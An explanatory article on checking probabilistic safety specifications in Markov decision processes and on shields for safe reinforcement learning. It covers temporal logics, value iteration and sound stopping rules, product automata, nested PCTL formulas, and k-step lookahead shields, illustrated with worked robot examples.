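# Probabilistic safety specifications in partially unknown environments: checking them and bounding the risk of violation

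## Markov decision processes, safety specifications and partial knowledge

A probabilistic safety specification requires the probability of some unsafe event to stay at or below a stated limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an autonomous taxi whose probability of colliding with another car may not exceed 0.5%. Such limits suit systems in partly random surroundings, where no useful behaviour is risk-free. Engineers check them with probabilistic model checking, a family of algorithms that determine whether a mathematical model satisfies a formula. The classical algorithms need a complete model, but an agent that learns about its surroundings as it goes has only a partial one, and researchers disagree about how much anyone can then guarantee.

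### States, actions, policies and paths

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (including a start state s₀), a set of actions, and a transition function T. A state describes the situation at one moment as completely as the model allows. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking an available action a in state s leads to state s′. For each s and a, these probabilities add up to 1 over all s′. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the system reached that state.

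An MDP combines random outcomes with choices. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, illustrates this with Orchard, a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The die roll is random, but when it shows a basket, the players choose which fruit to take. The tutorial's model of the full game has about 22,500 states.

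A path is the record of one run, s₀ a₁ s₁ a₂ s₂ …, in which every step has a probability above zero. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action, possibly at random, and it may depend on the whole path so far. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left, in which events such as "the system reaches an unsafe state" have a definite probability. Without a fixed policy, an MDP has a range of risks, from that of the safest policy to that of the least safe.

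Suppose a robot has to get from a start state to a goal. It can take a long route, which is always safe, or a short one through three cells. Once it enters the first cell, it cannot turn back. At the third cell, the floor gives way with probability 0.2; otherwise the robot reaches the goal. Each move takes one step, so the robot can fall only on the fourth step. The violation threshold p, the largest violation probability the specification allows, is 0.05.

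### Writing the requirement down

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens over time. Its best-known form, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes single paths. An LTL formula combines labels on states, such as "unsafe" or "open", with operators. X φ means that φ holds at the next step, F φ that it holds eventually, G φ that it holds now and at every later step, and φ U ψ that φ holds until ψ does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses LTL for a hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry, and whose inlet valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The water level must satisfy G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100), where ∧ means "and". The rule for closing the valve is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), which means that whenever the valve is open now and closed a second later,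 it stays closed for two more seconds.

The requirements that matter most for risk are shorter. The symbol ¬ means "not", and the horizon k is the number of future steps a check covers.

| In words | In symbols | True or false of |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | G ¬unsafe | one path |
| Safe for k steps | G≤k ¬unsafe | the first k steps of one path |
| Safe with probability at least 1 − p | ℙ≥1−p [G ¬unsafe] | a state, under a given policy |
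| Safe for k steps with probability at least 1 − p | ℙ≥1−p [G≤k ¬unsafe] | a state, under a given policy |

The formula ℙ≥1−p [G ¬unsafe] is equivalent to ℙ≤p [F unsafe], which means that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most p. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) uses the second form. If the policy has not been fixed, one must also specify whether the formula should hold for every policy or for at least one. In the robot example, requiring it for every policy means the building must be safe enough to meet the bound even if the robot always takes the short route. A designer who has yet to choose a controller asks whether at least one policy satisfies the formula.

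LTL has no symbol for probability, but one can put a single probability threshold around an LTL formula, as the lower half of the table does. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) makes the threshold part of the language, so that it can occur inside other formulas. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) sets out its grammar. State formulas are true or false of a state, and path formulas are true or false of a path. The operator ℙ≥q turns a path formula into a state formula, which can then be used inside another path formula. PCTL can therefore express ℙ≥0.95 [G ℙ≥0.99 [X ¬unsafe]], which means that with probability at least 0.95, the system only ever visits states from which the next step is safe with probability at least 0.99. LTL cannot express this, even with a threshold around the formula. However, PCTL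 allows only one temporal operator under each ℙ, so the valve condition, which has an X inside a G, does not fit the grammar as it stands.

Nesting probability limits makes it harder to find a suitable policy. According to Ohlmann and colleagues, an algorithm can find a policy in polynomial time when the specification is a set of limits without nesting, each requiring the policy to avoid certain states with at least a given probability, but for logics only slightly more expressive than PCTL, no algorithm can decide in general whether a suitable policy exists if policies may use memory and randomness. Most methods for constructing safe policies therefore handle only avoidance limits, and work on shields also usually specifies a single limit on the probability of reaching unsafe states.

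### Bad prefixes

A property of paths is a safety property if every path that violates it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, such that every continuation of that prefix also violates the property. Alechina and Logan's *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields* defines φ formally as a safety property if, for every path λ that violates φ, there is a position i such that λ[0…i] followed by any λ′ still violates φ. For the robot and the property "always safe", the bad prefix is the start, the three cells and the fall.

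"The drone eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property. No finite record of the flight can refute it, because the drone might still arrive however long it has circled. With a deadline, as in "the drone arrives within 30 minutes", it becomes a safety property, because if the drone has not arrived by minute 31, the record of its flight is a bad prefix.

This definition is useful because, if a finite beginning of a path is enough to establish a violation, a finite-state machine can detect it by reading the path step by step. Pairing the states of that machine with the states of the MDP gives a larger MDP in which the original formula, however intricate, becomes "never enter an unsafe state". For the water tank, the machine counts the seconds since the valve last moved. However, Alechina and Logan point out that the machine's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the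 formula.

Reaching one unsafe state refutes "always safe" for that run, but it does not refute "safe with probability at least 0.95", which is a claim about the whole tree of possible paths. Heck and colleagues stress that a monitor on a live system observes only one branch of this tree. Violations of the probabilistic claim still show up at a finite depth, though not on a single branch. Ohlmann and colleagues use the formula ℙ≥1/2 [G ¬a], which means "at least half of the paths avoid a forever". If the formula is false, then at some finite depth more than half of the probability has already reached a. If it is true, there may be no finite depth that proves it, because paths that have avoided a so far may reach it later.

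### Why learning agents needed shields

In reinforcement learning, an agent finds a policy by trying actions and collecting rewards. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) write in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* that such an agent has to explore unsafe behaviour to learn that it is unsafe. Negative rewards for accidents do not remove this problem, because they arrive after the accident. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) add in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent that has stopped exploring and acts on its best current knowledge is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

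A shield blocks or replaces actions that are too risky under a model of the environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield that assigns each state a set of allowed actions and does not interfere when the agent chooses one of them. A shield can either provide the agent with the allowed actions before it chooses or replace a forbidden choice afterward. In both cases, the shield works separately from the learning algorithm, so the algorithm's inner workings do not need to be verified.

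The first shields for reinforcement learning, introduced by Alshiekh and colleagues, rule out any possible violation. They ignore probabilities and treat the environment as an opponent that can choose any outcome the model permits. The construction works backwards from the unsafe states, which it marks as dangerous. It then marks every state in which, whatever the agent does, the opponent can force a move to a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region, and the shield allows exactly those actions whose possible outcomes all stay inside it.

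For the water tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, a rule that does not appear in the specification. The rule is needed because the valve, once opened, must stay open for three seconds, during which up to two litres a second could flow in and nothing could flow out. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield interferes no more than necessary. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action would leave a real chance of violation whatever the agent did next.

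Shielding works well where absolute safety is achievable. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in a grid with a second drone, and built the shield assuming that the second drone was trying to collide with the first. The shielded learner never had a collision and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded one took.

An absolute shield can be too strict when the environment is random. It would bar the robot from the short route at the start state but allow the long one. If the long route had a loose floor tile that gave way once in a million crossings, the shield would forbid both routes and leave the robot no allowed action. Heck and colleagues point out that a shield that blocks every action with any positive chance of later harm may block most actions, and Jansen and colleagues note that a policy meeting such a strict demand may not exist. In a second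 experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, wind could push the drone off course with a probability of 5% in each cell. With a shield threshold of zero, the drone learned to fly all the way round a building and ended with a lower reward than drones whose shields tolerated a risk of 3% or 5%. The later probabilistic shields therefore allow an action if its risk is small enough.

Constructing a shield with a threshold above zero requires knowing how probable the outcomes are, whereas an absolute shield requires knowing only which outcomes are possible.

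### Four kinds of ignorance

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) separates the randomness of a process from ignorance about it. Even someone who knows the exact biases of several coins cannot predict the next toss, but without knowing the biases, they could not tell which coin to bet on. In an MDP, this ignorance takes at least four forms, which need different remedies.

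The mildest case is to know the transition graph but not its probabilities. The graph records which states can follow which, so the robot's designers know that the third cell leads either to the goal or to a fall, but they do not know the figure 0.2. Kueffner and colleagues call this the grey-box setting, as opposed to a white box, where everything is known. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) assumes slightly less. It requires only the number of possible successors for each state and action, which is enough to tell when all of them have been observed. An absolute shield would work unchanged here, but for a probabilistic shield, small errors in the probabilities can matter a great deal. In the Orchard game, the best achievable chance of winning with a fair die is 0.63. When Volk and colleagues let the probability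 of each face lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36, instead of exactly 1/6, the answer ranged from 0.43, if the probabilities are always the least favourable allowed, to 0.80, if they are always the most favourable. A model with such ranges in place of exact probabilities is called an interval MDP.

The problem is harder in the black-box setting, where the graph itself is unknown. The designers may have watched many robots cross the third cell without trouble, but they do not know that the floor can give way, so their model has no transition to the fall. An absolute shield does not protect against the fall here either, because its guarantee covers only the outcomes in the model. Theorists usually add an assumption, typically a known lower bound on every nonzero transition probability.

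Both settings assume that the states are known. Tappler and colleagues drop that assumption and infer the states from recorded runs, each a sequence of actions and safety-relevant observations. Their algorithm first arranges the runs in a tree, so that runs with the same beginning share a branch, and counts how many runs pass along each edge. It then merges nodes whose futures do not differ significantly in a statistical test, and converts the counts into probabilities. Merged nodes become one state of the learned MDP. If the robot's three cells look alike to its sensors, too few recorded runs could lead the algorithm to merge cells that differ in how dangerous they are, and the learned model would then put the danger in the wrong place.

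The remaining form of ignorance is about the current state. The designers may know every state and every probability, while the robot's sensors cannot distinguish the second cell from the third. More data about the transition probabilities does not solve this problem. It is modelled as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the policy depends on observations instead of states. Sometimes partial observability makes little difference. In a variant of Orchard where another player secretly removes fruit before the start, Volk and colleagues computed a best winning probability of 0.660 for players who cannot see the trees, against 0.666 for players who can. In general, though, verifying a POMDP is undecidable, and Könighofer and colleagues suggest conservative shields that allow only some of the safe actions.

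How the data are collected matters as much as which parts of the model are unknown. An analyst may be able to try any action in any state, may only be able to run the system from its start state and reset it, or may have only a fixed set of past records. Kueffner and colleagues work with runs that can be restarted, and their method deliberately explores unsafe states in order to measure them. A simulated robot can fail many times to provide a good estimate of how often failure occurs, but a real robot must keep its probability of violation within p while it is still learning.

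## How a safety specification is checked against a known model

Suppose for now that the designers know every state, action and transition probability. They can then calculate the risk without running or simulating the system. They start at the unsafe states and work backwards one step at a time, much as they would to construct an absolute shield, but carry back probabilities instead of marks.

### Risk within k steps

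The simplest case is a fixed memoryless policy, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain. Write P(s, s′) for the probability of moving from s to s′, and xₙ(s) for the probability that a run starting in s reaches an unsafe state within n steps. Then:

- x₀(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise.
- xₙ₊₁(s) is 1 if s is unsafe. Otherwise it is the sum of P(s, s′) · xₙ(s′) over all s′.

The second rule holds because a run that reaches an unsafe state within n + 1 steps must take one step and then reach an unsafe state within n. Unsafe states keep the value 1 in every round, so a run that enters one counts as a violation even if it later returns to a safe state. In matrix form, each round multiplies the transition matrix by the current list of values, so a horizon of k takes k multiplications (Pranger, 2025, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, lecture slides).

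In an MDP the agent also has a choice at each step, and the second rule needs a maximum or a minimum over the available actions:

xₙ₊₁(s) = max over a (or min over a) of Σ T(s, a, s′) · xₙ(s′)

If the maximum probability of violation from the start state is at most the limit p, the system is safe whatever the agent does. If only the minimum is at most p, the agent can stay safe with a suitable policy. If the minimum exceeds p, no policy can meet the specification, and the designers must change the environment or relax the limit.

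For the robot with a long safe route and a short risky one, the calculation fits in a small table. Each entry is the probability that the robot falls within the remaining steps.

| Steps left | Third cell | Second cell | First cell | Start, taking the short route | Start, taking the long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
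| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The first 0.2 comes from the weak floor in the third cell, where the calculation is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0. This value then moves back one cell per round. For k = 3, both the maximum and the minimum at the start are 0, so the robot passes both tests with p = 0.05. For k = 4, the minimum is still 0 because the long route is available, but the maximum is 0.2, so a route that passes a three-step check fails a four-step check. In the first cell, with three or more steps left, the minimum is also 0.2 because the robot cannot turn back, so no policy can bring its risk down to 0.05.

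With a bounded horizon, the safest action can depend on how many steps remain. Suppose a ramp replaces the long route, and the robot slips off it with probability 0.1 on the first step but is safe after that. With three steps left, the short route is safer because the robot cannot reach the weak floor in time to fall. With four steps left, the ramp is safer because its risk is 0.1, compared with 0.2 for the short route. If the robot might pass this junction twice in one run, the lowest-risk policy may use the ramp the first time and the short route the second. Such a policy has to count steps, and the recursion produces it if the program records the best action for every state and every number of steps left.

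### Risk over an unlimited run

The specification ℙ≤p [F unsafe] has no time limit. A violation within n steps is also a violation within n + 1, so xₙ(s) can only rise as n grows. Since it cannot exceed 1, it approaches a limit x(s), the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. This limit satisfies the same equation without the step count:

x(s) = min over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · x(s′) for every safe state s, and x(s) = 1 for every unsafe one.

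Because n no longer appears, the best action depends only on the current state, and a memoryless policy without randomness achieves the minimum. Such a policy can also achieve the maximum, provided it breaks ties correctly. If the robot may also wait at the start, waiting and setting off along the short route tie, with a maximum risk of 0.2 each. But a robot that always waits never falls, so a policy must break such ties in favour of moving on to attain the maximum. These results apply only when risk is the sole objective. An agent that maximises discounted reward while keeping its risk below p may need memory, as Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

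The equations can have more than one solution. Once the robot reaches the goal it stays there, so the equation for the goal is x(goal) = x(goal), which any number satisfies. Setting x(goal) to 1 gives a risk of 1 all along the short route. The true probabilities are the smallest solution, called the least fixed point. Value iteration approaches this solution by starting from 0 at every safe state and repeating the recursion. Its nth round is the n-step check.

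Linear programming, which optimises a sum subject to linear inequalities, gives the same answer. For the maximum risk, the program minimises the sum of all x(s), where x(s) is 1 in unsafe states, 0 in states from which danger is unreachable, and, in every other state, at least Σ T(s, a, s′) · x(s′) for every action a. In the robot example, x is therefore at least 0.2 in the third cell, at least as large in the second cell as in the third, and so on back to the start. Minimising the sum makes each of these values exactly 0.2. For the minimum risk, the program first sets x(s) to 0 in every state from which some policy is certain to avoid danger, then reverses the inequalities and maximises the sum.

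Solving a linear program takes time polynomial in the size of the model. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states that value iteration needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case, but often beats general-purpose linear programming solvers on the usual benchmarks. Kueffner and colleagues call value iteration the method of choice in most modern tools. A common variant, Gauss–Seidel iteration, uses each new value as soon as it is available instead of waiting for the next round. On the short route, a single sweep from the third cell back to the start gives 0.2 everywhere. However, the variant's intermediate values no longer correspond to a definite number of steps.

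### When to stop iterating

Value iteration approaches the true risk from below and may never reach it, so a program needs a rule for stopping. The usual rule is to stop when no value has changed by more than some small ε in the last round, but the program can then stop while its estimate is still far below the true risk.

Suppose a robot is in a slippery hall. At each step it falls with probability 0.0005, gets out safely with probability 0.0005, and otherwise stays in the hall. Since falling and getting out are equally likely, its risk of falling is 0.5. Value iteration starts with an estimate of 0 and gives 0.0005 after one round. If the program stops once the change is below ε = 0.001, it stops here and reports one thousandth of the true risk. The hall then passes a check with a limit of p = 0.05, although its true risk is ten times that. A small enough ε would prevent the error in this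 hall, but the same error would occur in another hall where the probabilities of falling and getting out were much smaller.

The same error has occurred in real tools. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* reports tests on an MDP with 41 states in which the correct probability was 0.5, but the model checker MRMC returned 0 and PRISM returned about 0.1943. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) notes that on most case studies considered up to then, ordinary value iteration converged fast enough for the reported value to be within the requested error. But a user cannot tell from the output whether this holds for their model. The reported value also approaches the true risk from below, so it can prove a safety specification false but cannot prove it true. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model checkers offered only such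 lower bounds, with no sound stopping rule, until about a decade earlier.

The first repair was interval iteration, which Haddad and Monmege present in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*. It adds a second sequence that starts from 1 and decreases, and it stops when the two sequences are close enough. In the hall, the upper value after n rounds is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999ⁿ and the lower value is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.999ⁿ. They come within 0.001 of each other after 6,905 rounds. Checking only whether the risk exceeds 0.05 takes 106 rounds, because the lower value passes 0.05 in that round.

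The upper sequence can get stuck above the true value. Suppose the robot can walk back and forth between two rooms, and the only other exit leads to the short route. In the maximum-risk calculation, each room's upper value is at least the other's. If both start at 1, both stay at 1, although the true maximum is 0.2. Interval iteration therefore first analyses the transition graph and merges such rooms into a single state.

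*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) computes an upper bound from two probabilities that the iteration can track for each state as it runs: the probability x of having reached danger so far and the probability y that the outcome is still open. If u is the true risk in the hall, then u = x + y · u, so u = x / (1 − y). After one round, x is 0.0005 and y is 0.999, which gives u = 0.5. When a larger model has many undecided states with different risks, the algorithm uses the worst of them, which gives an upper bound that tightens as the iteration continues.

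Optimistic value iteration runs ordinary value iteration until the values seem to have settled, then adds a little to each to get a guess at an upper bound. It tests the guess by applying the recursion once more, and the guess passes if no value rises. In the hall, a guess of 0.6 becomes 0.5999 and passes, while a guess of 0.4 becomes 0.4001 and fails. The test is valid because the recursion preserves order. Value iteration starts below the guess, so if a round does not raise the guess, the iterated values stay at or below it however many rounds are run. If the guess fails, the algorithm iterates further and tries again, and on difficult models the repeated attempts can make it slower than the other two methods. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues find that none of the three is clearly best overall.

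An upper bound that passes this test is also a certificate, because a second program can confirm it with one round of arithmetic, without relying on the software that found it.

### Rules that depend on the past

So far a violation has meant entering an unsafe state, but many safety rules depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a hospital robot must never enter the kitchen (B) after the isolation ward (A) unless it has visited the disinfection station (C) in between. A map of the building does not record where the robot has been, so it cannot show whether the kitchen is currently forbidden.

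Write φ W ψ for "φ holds until ψ does, or for ever if ψ never does", an operator known as weak until. In LTL the rule is then G(A → (¬B W C)). An automaton with three states detects its bad prefixes:

| Current condition | Robot enters A | Robot enters B | Robot enters C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Contaminated | Clean | Clean |
| Contaminated | Contaminated | Violated | Clean |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

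Entering any other room leaves the condition unchanged. Each state in the product of the MDP and this automaton is a pair (s, q), where s is a room and q is a condition. If the robot takes action a in state (s, q), the product moves to (s′, q′) with probability T(s, a, s′), where q′ is the condition the table gives for q when the robot enters s′. A state is unsafe if q is "violated". *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction for safety formulas in general, including for models with uncertain probabilities.

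Suppose that when the robot heads from the corridor to the disinfection station, it ends up in the kitchen with probability 0.1. This move carries no immediate risk in the state (corridor, clean), but in (corridor, contaminated) it leads to a violation with probability 0.1. The product separates these two situations, even though the robot's location is the same in both, and the recursion applies to it as before. A memoryless policy on the product is a policy on the original MDP that remembers whether the robot is contaminated.

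The product here has at most three times as many states as the map. Some properties, such as "the robot visits the station again and again", cannot be shown false by any finite run, so the automaton has to accept or reject infinite runs. Checking these properties also reduces to variants of reachability.

### Nested formulas

When a PCTL formula has one probability limit inside another, a model checker starts with the innermost, labels the states that satisfy it, and uses that label like any other when it checks the next limit. This algorithm was first developed for Markov chains. *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems* (Bianco and de Alfaro, 1995) extended it to systems that also contain nondeterministic choices, with running time polynomial in the size of the system.

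Each temporal operator needs a calculation of its own:

- For X φ, one round of the recursion is enough.
- For φ U ψ, the checker runs a reachability calculation with ψ as the target, and gives the value 0 to every state where neither φ nor ψ holds, because a run that gets there has already failed.
- For G φ, it computes the probability of reaching a state where φ is false and subtracts the result from 1.

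In the nested formula from the previous section, ℙ≥0.95 [G ℙ≥0.99 [X ¬unsafe]], the inner part is false in the third cell of the robot's map, where the next step is safe with probability only 0.8, and in the state after a fall. The outer part therefore counts entering the third cell as a violation, even if the robot does not fall. The outer probability is 0 on the short route, where the robot is certain to enter that cell, and 1 on the long route. A plain limit on falls with p = 0.25 would permit the short route, but the nested formula rules it out because it limits the risk of each individual step.

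A specification can also combine separate probability limits. In one of Pranger's examples, the specification for a communication protocol that may lose messages requires that if the probability of losing the message completely within two steps is at least 0.1, then the probability of ever delivering it is below 0.9. The checker computes the two probabilities separately, compares each with its limit, and combines the true-or-false results.

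This method works for a fixed policy, and also when each limit ranges over all policies separately, which Ohlmann and colleagues describe as the common reading in model checking. It fails when the task is to find one policy that satisfies the whole formula, because whether a state satisfies the inner part then depends on the policy that the designer is still looking for. At a junction, the inner limit may require a left turn and the outer one a right turn, and a single policy has to satisfy both. If policies may use neither memory nor randomness, this problem is NP-complete for PCTL, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely. If they may use both, nobody knows whether an algorithm exists.

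Ohlmann and colleagues therefore restricted the logic. Their fragment, Continuing PCTL (CPCTL), permits labels, negated labels, "and", and probability limits on path formulas of the form φ W (φ ∧ ψ). It has no "or" and no "next" (X). It is called "continuing" because a system can put off satisfying a formula, as long as it stays in states whose labels do not rule the formula out and satisfies it later. "Always φ" is the special case in which ψ is impossible. The formula in the robot example falls outside the fragment because it contains an X, but ℙ≥0.9 [G ℙ≥0.6 [G ¬unsafe]] is inside it. This formula requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the system only ever visits states from which the chance of staying safe forever is at least 0.6.

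Such a formula can reject the safest policy. In an example by Ohlmann and colleagues, both probability limits are 7/12. The policy that is best at avoiding danger succeeds with probability 3/4. However, half of its runs pass through a state from which the chance of staying safe is below 7/12, although half of those runs still avoid danger. So its probability of staying in acceptable states throughout is only 1/2, and it fails. Another policy achieves 2/3 and passes. In their simulation of a robot on a partly polished floor, the best policy for the nested formula also took a corridor with a higher average risk of ending in an unsafe state, because the alternative more often led to places where the risk was high.

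To find such policies, the algorithm stores a set of profiles for each state instead of a single number. A profile lists probabilities that one policy can guarantee at the same time, for instance 0.9 for the outer path formula and 0.6 for the inner one. Each round builds new profiles for a state by choosing a mix of actions and a known profile for every possible successor state. These numbers are lower bounds on the probability of satisfying a formula, so stopping early can't overestimate that probability. The algorithm is guaranteed to find a policy if there is one that would still succeed with every limit raised slightly. As written, it stops only when it finds a policy, so it would run forever on a specification that no policy can satisfy.

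In *SC2* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli turned the method into a shield for reinforcement learning. They proved that the agent satisfies its CPCTL formula both during and after training, and that the best policy the shield permits earns as much reward as any policy satisfying the formula. They tested inner limits of 0.6 with outer limits of 0.5 and 0.9, and suggested treating a state that fails the inner limit as one where a human should take over. The guarantee depends on a correct model of the dynamics that matter for safety.

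### Tools and costs

PRISM and Storm, which *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (2025) names as standard tools, can do these calculations. The user describes the model in short commands instead of listing every state. In one command, the user might state that a robot below the top edge of a grid can move north, and that the move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in place. The program expands the commands into the full MDP. The user can then find the maximum risk within four steps with a query such as `Pmax=? [F<=4 "unsafe"]`. For the robot with the two routes, the answer is 0.2, and the corresponding query with `Pmin` gives 0. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, extends these methods to expected costs and to several objectives at once.

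The running time of a k-step check is proportional to k times the number of transitions with nonzero probability, because each round goes through all of them once. An MDP with 100,000 states, four actions in each and five possible outcomes per action has two million transitions. A horizon of 100 then takes about 200 million multiplications, or roughly a second on a laptop. Memory use hardly depends on k, because each round needs only the previous round's values, unless the user also wants the step-dependent policy. The running time of a check without a time limit can't be predicted this way, because the number of rounds depends on how slowly the values converge. For PCTL, the checker repeats such calculations for each probability limit in the formula. For LTL, the size of the model is multiplied by the number of automaton states.

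The number of states is usually the harder limit. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion joint states. Designers keep the model manageable by leaving out whatever does not affect safety. One test in *SC2* used a version of Pac-Man on a 15-by-19 grid. Tracking whether a coin had been eaten would have doubled the number of states for each coin. The safety model left the coins out because they affect the reward but not the danger from the ghost. It still had more than 100,000 states.

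## The case for checking a few steps ahead before each action

A model can still be too large to analyse after everything that does not affect safety is left out. Jansen and colleagues built a safety model of the arcade game PAC-MAN that ignores the dots the player has to collect. This cut the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹², still far too many to analyse as a single model. They therefore settled for k-step lookahead. Before each action, a shield checks the probability of a violation within the next k steps and blocks the action if that probability is too high. They claim a guarantee only for those k steps.

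### Relative and absolute shields

Let v(a) be the lowest probability of a violation within k steps that the agent can achieve after taking action a. This is the minimum from the backward recursion, with the first action fixed. Let v* be the smallest v(a) among the available actions.

The relative shield of Jansen and colleagues allows action a if δ · v(a) ≤ v*, where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. At the junction, the robot must choose between the ramp, with a risk of 0.1, and the short route, with a four-step risk of 0.2. With k = 4, the shield allows both if δ = 0.5 but blocks the short route if δ = 0.6. If the risk-free long route is also open, v* is 0, and any δ above 0 blocks both the ramp and the short route.

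*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) compares each action's risk with that of the safest action available, because in a random environment every action in a state may carry a large risk, and a fixed limit would then block them all. This ratio test always allows the safest action, so the agent never gets stuck and the shield doesn't change the lowest achievable risk. For the same reason, a program can compute the shield for each state separately and spread the work over many processors. The designer can also loosen the shield during a run by lowering δ when the agent stops making progress, then restoring it afterwards. However, the test sets no fixed limit on risk. If the safest action has a risk of 0.4, a shield with δ = 0.5 also allows an action with a risk of 0.8.

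The absolute shield does set a ceiling on risk. It allows action a if v(a) ≤ p, meaning that some way of continuing after a keeps the k-step risk within the violation threshold p. Könighofer and colleagues use this version in their 2025 overview, as does *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. With p = 0.05 and k = 4, the shield blocks the ramp and the short route but allows the long route.

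An absolute shield needs a fallback rule for states where no action passes the test. For example, a robot in the first cell of the short route can only go on, at a risk of 0.2. An agent can reach such a state even if all its actions have passed, because an action with a small risk sometimes turns out badly. The simplest fallback rule allows only the safest available action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* also allows actions whose probability of staying safe is within a fixed margin of the best. Könighofer and colleagues mention a third option, a predefined emergency action such as braking or landing.

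Both shields calculate the risk of action a as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterward. A stricter shield could use the highest k-step risk instead of the lowest, so that its bound would hold whatever the agent did next. Jansen and colleagues warn that this may leave the agent with too little freedom, or with no allowed actions.

Könighofer and colleagues defend the optimistic assumption with an example. An agent passes through four states, and in each one action A is harmless and action B leads to disaster with probability 0.1. The total risk must not exceed 0.1. They argue that a shield should allow B in the second state because the agent can still choose A from then on. A shield could instead allow B only if the agent has not used it before, but it would then restrict the agent because of past risks that did no harm, and such shields are hard to compute. A shield that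 never allowed B would work here, but in general the same rule can block every action even when safe policies exist. They acknowledge that their shield allows B at every step, so the total risk over the run can exceed 0.1.

### Why the horizon is finite

Jansen and colleagues argue that for many systems, the probability of a violation over an unlimited run is 1 whatever the agent does. Suppose a robot patrols a wet floor forever, and falls with probability 0.001 on a careful step and 0.05 on a hasty one. The shield has to evaluate the next step assuming that all later steps are careful. The risk of a fall within k steps is then 1 − 0.999ᵏ if the next step is careful and 1 − 0.95 × 0.999ᵏ⁻¹ if it is hasty.

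| Horizon k | Risk if the next step is careful | Risk if the next step is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.068 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.650 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 0.99996 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 |

At k = 20, an absolute shield with p = 0.05 allows the careful step and blocks the hasty one. A relative shield with δ = 0.5 does the same, since half of the hasty step's risk of 0.068 is more than the careful step's 0.020. Without a time limit, both steps have a risk of 1, and neither shield blocks either step. Both steps exceed the absolute shield's threshold, but its fallback rule allows them because they tie for safest. The relative shield allows both because δ · 1 ≤ 1.

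The same happens wherever every action in every state carries a risk of at least h, for some fixed h above 0. The probability of surviving n steps is then at most (1 − h)ⁿ, which shrinks to 0 under every policy. This argument does not apply to a run that can end safely. For the robot on its way to a goal, the risk with no time limit is 0 on the long route and 0.2 on the short one, which is enough to rank the routes. Policies for an endless run can also be compared by the average time until a violation, which is 1,000 steps for a robot that is always careful and 20 for one that is always hasty. But a designer who wants to limit the probability of a fall on an endless patrol has to set a time limit. Könighofer and colleagues suggest the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes.

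The threshold also has to suit the horizon. From k = 52 onwards, even the careful step has a risk above 0.05, so a shield with p = 0.05 would always have to use its fallback rule.

Jansen and colleagues add that a model learned from observations is only approximately right, and that its errors accumulate as the horizon grows. If the true risk of each careful step were 0.002 and the model's estimate were 0.001, the predicted risk would be about 1 percentage point too low over 10 steps and 24 points too low over 500.

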